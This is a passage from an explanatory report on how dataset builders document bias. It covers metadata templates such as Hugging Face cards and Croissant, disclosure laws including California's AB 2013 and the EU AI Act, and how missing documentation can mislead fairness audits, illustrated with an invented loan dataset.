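| German (credit), age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), sex | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions), skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing a group completely made results significantly worse in only two of the eight cases, while changing all the favourable labels did so in six. The other two, Compas and Folktables, had the weakest proxies. This makes sense, because a model has trouble learning to score women lower when it cannot use proxies to identify them. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies, label bias did less damage.

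The loan officers mislabeled 100 of the 500 women who could repay, which corresponds to the 20% column. In the Adult dataset, mislabeling at that rate harmed women as much as removing all women from the training data. In the German dataset, the only one about loans, the increase from 0.07 to 0.10 was well within the variation between runs. How much harm 100 wrong labels would do therefore depends a good deal on the rest of the dataset.

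Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that, with 20% of the labels changed, a disadvantaged group may do better if it is left out of training altogether. This happened in six of the eight cases, but most of the differences were smaller than their standard deviations, so the evidence is weak. They warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. Their tests involved classifying records or medical images, and the results may well not apply to a speech recogniser trained without any recordings of an accent.

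The easiest fault to count in a dataset may not be the most harmful. Anyone can report how many women a dataset contains if it has a column for sex, but reporting label bias requires some idea of what the labels should have been.

The profile can only partly help with this. SD rose when the researchers added label bias to nearly all the datasets, though barely for Compas. They set no threshold for how much is too much, and they concede that it may be impossible to distinguish bias from data that accurately reflects differences between groups. If only 400 women in the loan dataset had been able to repay, the label counts would have been the same. The builder knows from the check against outside records that 100 labels are wrong, and the profile cannot replace a sentence that says so. The profile is more useful to builders who have not looked for problems, because they can calculate it without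 suspecting anything.

### Bias and power

Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, object to the word "bias" for a different reason, arguing that it turns questions about power into technical faults. In 2015, Facebook's system for enforcing its "real name" policy rejected the names of hundreds of Indigenous users in North America and cancelled their accounts. Miceli and colleagues say it isn't wrong to call this underrepresentation and add more Indigenous names to the training data, but that this leaves out who decides what a real name is, and whether Facebook needed the policy.

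They also reject the idea that bias is a distortion of some true value, because people with particular interests decide what to record and how to classify it. They ask anyone who claims to have "debiased" a dataset according to whom, and for whom. Correcting a fault may hurt the people it is supposed to help. A more accurate face recogniser, for instance, could make it easier for police to watch Black people who are already under heavy surveillance.

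In the loan dataset, an entry on label bias attributes the fault to the officers. Miceli and colleagues similarly complain that research on data labellers often treats the labellers' opinions as the source of error, although managers and clients tell them how to label. The bank may have told its officers to count a career break as a risk. In that case, the policy made the 100 labels wrong, and the officers applied it correctly.

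The best reply is that an auditor needs something to measure. To judge whether a lender's model treats women worse, an auditor can compare error rates for men and women, but there is no similar calculation for a worldview. Ceccon and colleagues note that rules on AI already require developers to look for bias without defining how, so developers are unsure what would satisfy the law. Dropping the measurable part would add to that uncertainty.

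Documentation can include both. Miceli and colleagues want it to describe the social conditions in which people design and produce data. Many of these are plain facts that a builder may know. The loan entry could say who wrote the officers' guidelines, whether a career break counted against applicants, and whether the bank ever asked the women it turned down. An auditor could then test whether the wrong labels were concentrated among women with career breaks.

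## How much depends on the form having a field for bias?

Most dataset builders publish through a site or conference that gives them a form or template to fill in. If the form has no field for bias, a builder who knows of a problem has to volunteer it, perhaps in a general description. Missing fields seem to lead builders to leave out some information, but the effect looks small for bias, because most builders who have a field for it leave it empty.

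### One hundred popular datasets

Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, compared four dataset-sharing sites: Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the University of California, Irvine (UCI) repository. They chose 25 popular datasets from each site, judging popularity by downloads where they could, and read only the page where people download the data. They checked each page for 39 pieces of information, mostly taken from "Datasheets for Datasets". The table shows how many pages included each of a selection of these.

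| Information on the page | Hugging Face | Kaggle | OpenML | UCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, or offensive or otherwise dangerous content | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Uses to avoid | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Who cleaned or labelled the data | 44% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Links to papers or systems that use the data | 92% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Missing values | 0% | 12% | 100% | 88% |
| Licence | 48% | 68% | 100% | 100% |

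Links to papers are the clearest sign that forms matter. Nearly every page on the two sites with a field for these links had them, and no page on the other two did. Rondina and colleagues conclude that the sites could do a lot to improve documentation. Summary statistics follow a similar pattern, although the paper gives UCI's figure as 100% in the text and 0% in the table. The table is probably right, since the overall figure of 50% fits two sites at 100% and two at 0%.

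The result for bias is much weaker, because 12% of 25 pages is only three pages. If three pages were picked at random from the 100, there would be about a 1 in 18 chance that all three came from the same site. Hugging Face also differed from the other sites in ways unrelated to its template. All 25 of its pages had changed since the start of 2021, and none of those on OpenML or UCI had, so the Hugging Face builders may have been writing when people talked more about bias. Its datasets at the time were mostly text, where offensive content is a common worry, and a warning about offensive content counted in the same row as one about bias.

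Only 38 of the 100 datasets concerned people and so called for a mention of bias. Four of these were on Hugging Face and 34 were on the other three sites, which makes it more striking that no page on those three sites mentioned bias. Seven of the 25 UCI pages did describe errors, noise or redundant records, so some builders there had found a place to admit other faults in their data.

If the heading for bias in Hugging Face's template accounts for the whole difference, it would have raised the share of pages with something on bias or dangerous content from nothing to 12%, while a field for links raised the share with links from nothing to nearly 100%. Software can compile links or count missing values, but somebody has to write about bias. The share was 44% for information about the people who cleaned or labelled the data, which Rondina and colleagues credit to tags on the dataset card. Tags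 take less effort than a paragraph but also give less information.

Larger counts also suggest that a field does little by itself, since about nine in ten Hugging Face cards had nothing in the section that includes bias. NeurIPS came close to testing this in 2025, when authors mostly completed the required metadata fields but hardly used the optional ones on responsible AI. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because hosting sites filled in most of the required fields automatically. NeurIPS responded that authors needed clearer instructions and that hosting sites should help produce the responsible AI entries.

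### What current forms ask for

Hugging Face encourages uploaders to write about bias but does not require it. Its guide for uploaders, *Dataset Cards*, calls information about potential biases "a good idea". The older template, Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for [Dataset Name]*, has the heading "Discussion of Biases", while a newer one has "Bias, Risks, and Limitations".

Both templates come with "More Information Needed" under each heading, and an older guide, Hugging Face's *Create a dataset card*, says uploaders can write this in any field they are unable to complete. The phrase shows that information is missing but not why. One unfilled card on Hugging Face also contains the newer template's sentence that users "should be made aware of the risks, biases and limitations" of the dataset. A researcher who searched cards for "biases" would count this card as a mention, even though its uploader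 had written nothing.

The Croissant metadata format builds on schema.org, a shared vocabulary that lets search engines read the descriptions on web pages. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), published by MLCommons, the consortium that maintains the format, lists the schema.org properties that every Croissant file must or should have. They include a name, description, licence, creator and publication date, but nothing on bias. A builder could still mention bias in the description.

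Croissant's responsible-AI extension has a field for bias, `rai:dataBiases`, which MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) defines as a "description of biases in dataset, if applicable". The designers modelled this field, and those for limitations and social impact, on Hugging Face's documentation. They took other fields, such as those on how the data was collected, from Kaggle.

NeurIPS warns authors that the Croissant files Kaggle and OpenML generate have only the core fields, without the extension. The evidence for UCI is indirect. None of its 25 popular pages had anything on bias. The table below covers the fields themselves, except any that laws require.

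| Form | Field for bias | Required? | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, older template | "Discussion of Biases" | No | Free text |
| Hugging Face, newer template | "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" | No | Free text |
| Croissant files generated by Kaggle and OpenML | None | – | – |
| Schema.org properties that Croissant requires or recommends | None | – | – |
| Croissant with the responsible-AI extension | `rai:dataBiases` | No | Free text under a machine-readable label |
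| NeurIPS 2026 dataset submissions | `rai:dataBiases` | Yes | The same |

Of these, only NeurIPS requires an entry, under the rule that Vanschoren and colleagues announced in May 2026. Missing answers may be grounds for rejection, according to its hosting guidelines. Under those guidelines, the entry should cover "known or suspected biases", including selection bias, label bias and demographic skew, and their likely effect on a model. A team therefore doesn't need to confirm a problem before reporting it.

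A copy of NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, the tool for filling in these fields, has instructions for authors to describe a dataset's actual distribution rather than write that it "may contain demographic bias". They might report, for example, that most of their labellers came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada and had been to university, and that the labellers' judgements of quality reflect this. An author who follows this advice will write a far more useful entry than the field's heading alone would suggest.

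### Machine-readable labels

Earlier documentation was hard for software to process because builders wrote it in ordinary language with no standard structure. Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) presented the Croissant extension as a solution in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*. Yet 19 of its 20 fields still hold text, including the one for the number of labels per item. A program can find the entry on bias in any Croissant file, but it cannot tell from the field's name which group, if any, the entry concerns, such as women or older people.

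The specification itself contains a bias field filled in with the wrong information. One of the real datasets it uses as examples is ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte multilingual text collection that researchers built to train the language model BLOOM. The ROOTS entry under `rai:dataBiases` describes ratings of conversations and the small number of ethnic groups, age groups and genders among the raters, but ROOTS is not a set of rated conversations. The description belongs to another example, DICES-350, in which 104 people judged the safety of chatbot conversations, and it appears word for word under both datasets. Jain and colleagues' paper repeats part of it in its own ROOTS example.

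The ROOTS example does include a relevant warning, that the collection "over-represents privileged voices and language varieties", but it appears under `rai:dataLimitations`. Someone who searched only the bias field would find a detailed, plausible description of the wrong dataset and miss the real problem. This was probably a copying error, but people who knew the format well made it in the document meant to explain the format.

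The boundary between the two fields is unclear. NeurIPS asks authors to use the limitations field for underrepresented populations and the biases field for groups that may be underrepresented. A careful author would put the same fact in both, but another might reasonably choose one.

Even a correctly filled bias field may have little to do with fairness. The specification's example for The Stack, a large collection of code, reports that popular programming languages such as C outnumber niche ones such as Julia. It also reports that English makes up about 96% of the natural language in Python files, which matters more to programmers who write comments in other languages.

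NeurIPS gives authors a validator to check their file before submission. A copy on Hugging Face under the NeurIPS name lists four checks: the file is valid, it follows the Croissant schema, it includes the required responsible-AI fields, and the data loads in reasonable time. None of these would catch a bias statement copied from another dataset. A reviewer might, but 11% of the 155 reviewers who answered NeurIPS's 2025 survey had judged the datasets from the papers, without looking at the data directly.

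### Scores in place of descriptions

A site could calculate measures from the data instead of relying on builders' descriptions. ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a technical report from the European standards body, defines 18 measures, with a formula and an example for each. Two are explicitly about bias, "Measurement Bias" and "Representation Bias". The others include completeness, accuracy, label quality and anonymity. The report does not oblige anyone to use them, but the working group has built a free tool that scores a dataset on all 18.

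ETSI tried the measures on two public datasets, assessing measurement bias in sensor readings from aircraft engines and representation bias in US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Markovic (2026) reported in September, in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, that about 31% of men in the census data were labelled high earners, but only 11% of women. ETSI treats a gap of nearly three to one as a warning sign.

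The gap is worth reporting, but it doesn't show that any label is wrong, because men may really have been about three times as likely to earn that much. In the loan dataset from the previous section, the gap was much smaller, 50% against 40%, yet 100 of the women's labels were wrong.

A score can appear on a page even if the builder writes nothing, as statistics do on Kaggle. But calculating it requires a column for the attribute at issue, such as sex, and many datasets don't have one.

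### Data that changes after release

A single description of bias can go out of date when a dataset keeps growing. Suppose an app has 10,000 voice recordings, 2,000 of them from people over 60, and its builders write that one recording in five comes from an older speaker. The app then adds 40,000 recordings, but only 1,000 are from people over 60. Their share is now 3,000 out of 50,000, or 6%. A user who relies on the original entry will expect more than three times as many older voices as there are.

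The version number may not show the change. Croissant lets builders mark such a collection as a live dataset, but MLCommons recommends changing the version only when the structure changes or an update breaks existing uses. If the new files only add recent data, the number should stay the same. MLCommons also allows a new version when the data's meaning changes substantially for users, and a builder could argue that a sharp fall in older speakers qualifies. It would be simpler to date the entry on bias and state which recordings it covers.

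Rondina and colleagues found no erratum on any of the 100 dataset pages they examined, and no information about how builders handled older versions. Users of these popular datasets apparently had little help in working out whether a description still applied.

### Combined datasets

When builders merge datasets, a fault that did not matter in the original may matter in the new one. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, an August 2026 audit, traces several such mergers in Swahili. One dataset of political hate speech presents 101,014 items, which its builders assembled from three earlier collections, including AfriSenti, a set of tweets labelled as positive, negative or neutral. The audit reports that the builders of a sentiment collection in its sample, apparently AfriSenti, had deleted offensive content while gathering the tweets.

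That was a reasonable choice for studying sentiment, but it removed what a hate speech detector needs to learn from. The original builders could have described their data accurately and still not listed the deletion as a bias. The team that merged the data could more easily see the problem, if it knew about the deletion.

Merging datasets can also produce balanced totals that hide an imbalance. Suppose one dataset has 1,000 city speakers, 800 of them men, and another has 1,000 village speakers, 800 of them women. The combined dataset has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, so an entry describing it as balanced by sex would be true. But it would include only 200 village men and 200 city women, and a speech recogniser trained on it might do badly on both groups.

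NeurIPS requires authors to list the datasets theirs came from, and its editor warns that inherited biases "travel with the data". The minimum entry for each source is a web address, so a user has to follow the links and will learn about those biases only if the earlier builders recorded them. According to MLCommons (2026), Croissant 1.1 records the history in more detail and can link a dataset, file or individual record to its source. It also has standard codes for consent and permitted uses, so that software can check whether a proposed use is allowed. The announcement describes nothing comparable for bias.

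### Collections whose parts differ

The August audit gives the best evidence that a single description of a whole collection can mislead users about one part of it. It examined 25 single-language parts of 21 resources on harmful content and AI safety, in Hausa, Swahili and French. One was the Kenyan part of XtremeSpeech, a collection of extreme speech from four countries. XtremeSpeech's builders had recruited local fact-checkers as labellers and published a full data statement, and the audit calls the collection's documentation exemplary. But the labellers of the Kenyan passages agreed little with one another, with an agreement score of 0.13.

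The score is a version of kappa (κ), which measures how much more often labellers agree than they would by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means that labellers always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance would produce. Suppose two people sorting passages into the collection's three categories, derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous, would agree 40% of the time by chance. A κ of 0.13 would then mean that they agreed on about 48% of passages:

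0.40 + 0.13 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.478

If the rate of chance agreement were the same, the κ of 0.75 for the Hausa part of AfriHate, another hate speech collection, would mean that labellers agreed 85% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the 40% rate of chance agreement is an assumption and researchers calculate κ in slightly different ways, but the difference is still large. A developer who trains a filter on the Kenyan labels is using judgements that a second labeller would often have made differently.

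The audit attributes the low agreement to a mismatch between the categories, which were designed for comparing countries, and the distinctions that Kenyan labellers shared. This is plausible, but the score alone cannot confirm it, since difficult passages or unclear instructions could also lower agreement, even among careful labellers.

XtremeSpeech openly reports and discusses the low score, but a user who reads the general account of how carefully its builders chose their labellers may assume that the labels are equally reliable throughout the dataset. The description can also mislead users about what the Kenyan part contains, since only about 8% of it is purely Swahili.

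Other collections had similar differences between languages. In AfriHate, κ was 0.75 for Hausa but 0.55 for Swahili. UbuntuGuard, a safety test in ten African languages, used the same translation process for Hausa and Swahili and set 70 as the lowest acceptable quality score. Swahili policy documents scored 93.30 and Hausa ones 66.37. UbuntuGuard released both, but it also published the Hausa score, so anyone who checked that language could see it was below the minimum.

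Users could not make even this comparison for most of the languages, because only six of the 25 parts had their own published agreement score. One collection, RTP-LX, reported a single overall figure and showed the results for each language only in a colour chart without numbers, although its files contained the numbers. The audit covers just three languages and had a single person judge each part, so its ratings of how serious the gaps are deserve some caution. The agreement scores do not depend on those ratings, because they come from the datasets' own papers.

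NeurIPS requires a separate Croissant file for each dataset in a collection, but this may not help when a builder treats four countries or ten languages as one dataset. Croissant allows several entries under `rai:dataBiases`, so a builder could write one for each language, but only the wording of an entry would link it to the records it describes. Bridge2AI, an American programme that prepares biomedical data for AI, has a schema with a `known_biases` field that can apply to a subset as well as to a whole dataset. With a field like that, XtremeSpeech's builders could have attached the score of 0.13 directly to the Kenyan passages.

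## Do disclosure laws make developers report bias?

Disclosure laws have done little so far to make developers report bias. California's law on training data does not include bias among its required disclosures. From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require some developers to examine their data for bias and keep a record, but the record will not be public. A US rule on health software already requires a description of fairness and representativeness, though the government has proposed to scrap that requirement.

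All three laws place the duty of disclosure on companies that supply a finished model or product. Someone who only builds a dataset and uploads it to a sharing site generally has no duty under them. The laws may still affect dataset builders indirectly, because a developer who has to describe its data may ask the builder about it.

### California's twelve items

California passed Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, if developers have released them to Californians since the start of 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of the training datasets on its website. Under section 3111 of the California Civil Code, the summary must cover:

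1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, which can be a general range
4. the types of data points, or the types of labels if the data has labels
5. whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
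8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
10. when the data was collected
11. when the developer first used it
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, which a computer generates

None of the twelve items concerns bias, fairness or which groups of people appear in the data. Suppose a company trains a chatbot for loan officers on the bank's dataset from earlier sections, which wrongly labels 100 women who could repay as bad risks. The company could accurately write that the data came from a bank, contains 2,000 records with personal information, and has the labels "good risk" and "bad risk". It could also answer the other items accurately without mentioning the 100 women.

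The list is not exhaustive, so the state could argue that a proper summary should disclose a serious known problem. But the law contains no instruction to disclose one.

Bias did come up while the legislature was considering the bill. An appeals court brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports the law, quotes a Senate analysis as saying that transparency about training data "helps identify and mitigate biases". It seems developers were expected to describe their data so that other people could find the bias. That can work only if the descriptions are specific enough to investigate.

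### What companies have published

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026), who also co-wrote the interview study discussed earlier, calls early compliance with the Californian and European rules "broad and vague". He says the disclosure statements give readers no way to judge whether a dataset might disproportionately affect certain groups. He reports that OpenAI's California disclosure lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. These categories would fit many large language models.

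This last criticism applies more to the law than to the companies. AB 2013 doesn't require developers to write about bias, so leaving it out doesn't show poor compliance. Vague answers about sources can, because the law does require developers to disclose their sources.

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Stanford researchers score AI companies on what they disclose. Orr reports that the December 2025 edition found training data to be among the most opaque subjects, especially how companies acquired it and its characteristics. The index describes the category that includes training data and computing power as "the least transparent yet most heterogeneous" (quoted by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology). In other words, companies disclosed little on average but differed a good deal, so at least some of them found it possible to disclose more.

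The index came out a month before AB 2013 took effect, so it is a useful baseline but can't show whether the law has failed. A later edition could show whether companies became more open about their data, though it would be hard to separate the effect of California's law from that of the European one.

### xAI's challenge

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, and posted a short disclosure the next day. xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes this disclosure as a precaution that reveals no trade secrets. The company asked a federal court to stop the state from enforcing the law while the case continued.

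xAI's first argument was that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. If xAI disclosed where it gets its data and how it cleans it, rivals could acquire the same data and copy the method, so the information would lose its value. AB 2013 has no procedure for withholding confidential details. LawAI points out that another Californian AI law, SB 53, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

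Bonta replied that AB 2013 does not require companies to disclose trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law*. Judge Jesus Bernal accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive.

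The second argument, about speech, brought bias into the case. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including statements of fact. xAI argued that a law meant to "identify and mitigate biases" was an attempt to influence the opinions its models express. It also warned that developers might drop datasets they feared California would consider too biased.

The judge was not persuaded by xAI's challenge, according to long extracts from the ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). xAI had complained of an attempt to expose data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", but the judge traced that phrase to a trade union federation that supported the bill and found nothing like it in the law itself. The judge treated the disclosures as commercial speech, which states have more freedom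 to regulate. Commercial speech here means information that helps people decide whether to use a product, and a customer might reasonably want to know, for example, whether a model's training included certain medical data.

On 4 March 2026 the judge refused to block the law, but saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free speech claim. xAI also argued that the law was too vague because it does not define "dataset" or specify how long a summary should be. The judge answered that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint, and that the law follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a precise list.

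xAI appealed. In July, Bonta told the appeals court that the law requires factual information that helps consumers choose between models, and called this "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports.

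The outcome could affect how future laws ask about bias. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same appeals court had earlier rejected a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated particular kinds of content. As Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology explain, the answers would have revealed the companies' opinions on politically contested subjects. A developer could make a similar objection to a law requiring it to "describe the biases" in its data, particularly since xAI already treats bias as a matter of political opinion.

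The group replies that bias in data is a technical fault. For example, a traffic model trained only on weekday journeys will predict weekend traffic badly, and no politics is involved. That is right about traffic, but some cases are harder because people may disagree about whether an accurate record of unfair decisions is biased. A duty to report plain facts, such as the number of women in a dataset, would probably be easier to defend in court.

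### Contents and reasons

Orr argues that more detailed lists of contents would not solve the problem, because they don't explain why developers included some data and left other data out. Without those reasons, people outside the company struggle to contest the choices. He also argues that documentation tends to turn an improvised process into a tidy story, which makes the decisions look inevitable.

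One of his examples is web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own, but outsiders do not know how the crawlers find new pages or which they collect first. Research on crawling suggests that these choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Two companies could therefore truthfully list "public web pages" as a source and have quite different data.

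The obscenity filter that removed LGBTQI+ health information from C4 also supports Orr's view. AB 2013's item on cleaning would require a developer that used such a filter to disclose it and its purpose. The developer could comply by writing "We filtered the text to remove obscene material," without telling readers what else the filter had removed.

The C4 example also shows a limit to Orr's argument. If the builders had published their reason for using an unedited word list, people could have challenged the decision more easily. But someone training a model on C4 mainly needed to know what was missing from the dataset. A company can sincerely explain a choice without disclosing its known effects, so a law about bias would have to require disclosure of those effects too.

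There is a reasonable case for even a high-level summary. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology compare it to a food ingredient list, which helps people who know what they want to avoid. A summary that names a source also lets outsiders look it up. Popular AI notes that illustrators could use a dataset's name and collection dates to investigate whether a model was trained on their drawings. Similarly, a researcher who learned that a model was trained on C4 could read about the filter, even if the developer had never mentioned it.

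A researcher can look up a dataset only if the developer names it, and "publicly available internet sources" doesn't name one. Some of the law's claimed benefits also depend on facts that developers don't have to disclose. The nonprofit's brief gives the example of a medical imaging model that was trained only on patients above a certain age and misses dangerous symptoms in younger ones. None of the law's twelve items would require the developer to disclose the patients' ages.

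xAI makes a similar point for the opposite purpose. It argues that the law fails consumers because it does not make developers warn the public about risks, and that test results would be more useful than lists of data. As a criticism of what the law requires on bias, this is fair, although xAI offers it as a reason to disclose less about data.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

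Providers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. According to the Act's introductory text, this should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, enforce their rights. The provision itself does not mention bias. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

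The requirement on bias applies to a separate document, which these providers keep for the Commission's AI Office and do not have to publish. It must cover how they obtained and selected the data and, where applicable, their methods for detecting identifiable biases. It is not expressly required to include the results, so a company could describe elaborate checks without recording that those checks found too few older speakers.

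The duties for high-risk systems are much stronger. Developers who train such a system must examine their data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. They must take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce these biases, and look for gaps in the data that could stop the system from complying with the law. The data must be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Before putting the system on the market, developers must write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance.

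Under these rules, unlike under AB 2013, a developer can't excuse missing documentation by saying that nobody looked for bias. This matters because the interviews showed that much missing documentation probably comes from teams that never checked. A lender that trained a model on the bank's dataset would have to investigate whether the loan officers' labels disadvantaged women. If someone at the lender already knew about the 100 wrong labels, leaving them out of the file would make it hard to argue that the investigation was adequate. But the Act doesn't prescribe a measure of bias, so a developer could choose one that missed the problem.

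None of these duties applies yet. Most high-risk systems were due to be covered from 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July. It delayed the duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for employment, education and credit, according to the National Law Review, and until 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, according to the law firm VdA. Until the duties apply, there will be no evidence on whether enforcing them makes developers record more of what they know.

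The same amendment extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help teams that privacy law now stops from comparing results between groups, although they would still need people to share that data.

### A health rule that names fairness

The clearest requirement to write about bias applies to American health software. In January 2024, ONC, the federal office that certifies electronic health record systems, published a final rule covering "predictive decision support interventions" (ONC, 2024). These tools use patterns in past data to estimate, for example, a patient's risk of sepsis. Developers who supply such a tool as part of certified software must give users detailed information about it, called source attributes.

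The required attributes include how well the training data represented different demographic groups, how relevant it was to the setting where clinicians will use the tool, and what the developer did to make the results fair and reduce bias. A developer whose training data came mostly from White patients could not accurately describe how representative it was without disclosing this. The rule has a wide reach because certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

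On 29 December 2025 the same office, now called ASTP/ONC, proposed removing these requirements. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, its two main reasons were that nobody had demonstrated that the requirements were clinically useful and that removing them fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Public comments closed in February 2026. In *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification*, Drummond Group advised developers not to remove anything while the rule was only a proposal. In August 2026 the office still presented its document on the change, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, as a proposal, so the requirements probably still stood then.

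The lack of evidence that disclosure is useful is a weaker objection than it sounds. A doctor with a patient waiting is unlikely to read about training data, but the person who chooses the hospital's software might. To find out whether the information helps, researchers would need to study how hospitals choose software, for example by checking whether hospitals with many Black patients avoid tools whose training data included few Black patients.

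### Who can read the unpublished records

Under these rules, the documents with the most about bias generally have the fewest readers.

| Document | Content on bias | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| California summary | None required | Anyone |
| EU summary for general-purpose models | None required | Anyone |
| EU technical file for general-purpose models | Methods for detecting bias, where applicable | The AI Office and, on request, national authorities |
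| EU technical file for high-risk systems | Evidence that the developer examined the data and dealt with bias | Regulators |
| US source attributes | Representativeness of the data and steps taken on fairness | Users of the certified software |

For high-risk systems, the national authorities that supervise products can demand the technical file and, where they need it, access to the training data. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain documentation when their work requires it. Both must generally keep trade secrets confidential. A business that buys the system receives instructions for use, which should, where appropriate, cover its performance for particular groups and relevant facts about the training data.

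Neither outside researchers nor other developers who want to train on the same dataset have a general right to read the technical file. If a lender recorded the 100 wrong labels in its file, a regulator could read about them, but they might still be missing from the dataset's public page.

AB 2013 does not require companies to file anything confidential with the state, so most people will see only the public summary it requires. More details could come out in a lawsuit, but often only to the people involved. xAI notes that courts have issued protective orders to keep AI training data confidential, including in a case against OpenAI. Under such an order, the lawyers might learn about a bias but be unable to tell people who use the data.

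## What does missing documentation do to model audits?

Missing documentation can lead an auditor to clear a model that treats one group worse, even if every calculation in the audit is correct. It can also leave an auditor who finds a difference between groups unable to explain it. Auditors can work around missing information, for example by using software to estimate people's sex or race, but these workarounds add errors.

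In the real cases below, the documentation was wrong or missing, but there is no evidence that anyone knowingly withheld a problem when releasing the data. The invented bank loan dataset from earlier sections illustrates what withholding a problem could do.

### What an auditor needs to know about the data

To check whether a model treats groups equally, an auditor usually runs it on a test dataset, sorts the results by group and compares them. The data file alone often lacks the information needed to do this properly.

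The auditor first has to know which groups can be told apart in the data. A column headed "sex" might hold people's own answers, a clerk's assumptions or a code that mixes men with women. If the builder merged several small ethnic groups into "other", nobody can check how the model treats each one.

An auditor also needs the right answers to count a model's mistakes. For example, the true positive rate, a common measure, is the share of people with a good outcome whom the model correctly identifies. Auditors normally take the outcome from the dataset's labels, so they need to know who decided those labels and how.

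An audit's results apply only to people like those in the data. If a bank's dataset covers only customers who received a loan, an audit based on it can't show how the model treats the kind of applicant the bank used to turn down.

Cleaning a dataset can change who is in it. Suppose a builder deletes every application without a credit history, which removes 300 of 400 recent immigrants but only 100 of 1,600 other applicants. The only recent immigrants left for the auditor to test the model on would be the 100 who are easiest to assess, and the file would show no sign of the deletions.

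An auditor who sees a blank entry at least knows to ask about it. One email may be enough if the builder knows the answer, but if nobody ever looked, somebody has to collect the evidence. A wrong entry is worse than a blank in one respect, because the auditor has no reason to question it.

### An audit of the loan dataset

In the loan dataset, 500 women could repay, but officers marked 100 of them as bad risks. Suppose a lender trains a model that reproduces the officers' labels exactly, so it approves 500 of the 1,000 men and 400 of the 1,000 women. The dataset's builder knows about the 100 wrong labels but described the column only as "creditworthiness".

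| Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, of those labelled good risks | 500 of 500 (100%) | 400 of 400 (100%) |
| Approved, of those labelled bad risks | 0 of 500 (0%) | 0 of 600 (0%) |
| Approved, of all applicants | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| Able to repay, of those approved | 500 of 500 (100%) | 400 of 400 (100%) |
| Approved, of those able to repay | 500 of 500 (100%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |

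An auditor who trusts the labels would calculate the first two rows and find no difference between men and women. The model is perfect by these measures because the labels are the officers' judgements and the model's predictions match them.

The approval rates do differ, but their ratio of 0.80 just passes the US four-fifths rule, as the officers' decisions did. If the model had refused one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.798 and would have failed. Even an auditor worried about the ratio might accept the lender's explanation that fewer women were good risks, since the labels support it.

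Waiting to see who repays would not reveal the problem either. Everyone the model approves can repay, and the lender never lends to the 100 women the model wrongly refuses, so it has no repayment records for them.

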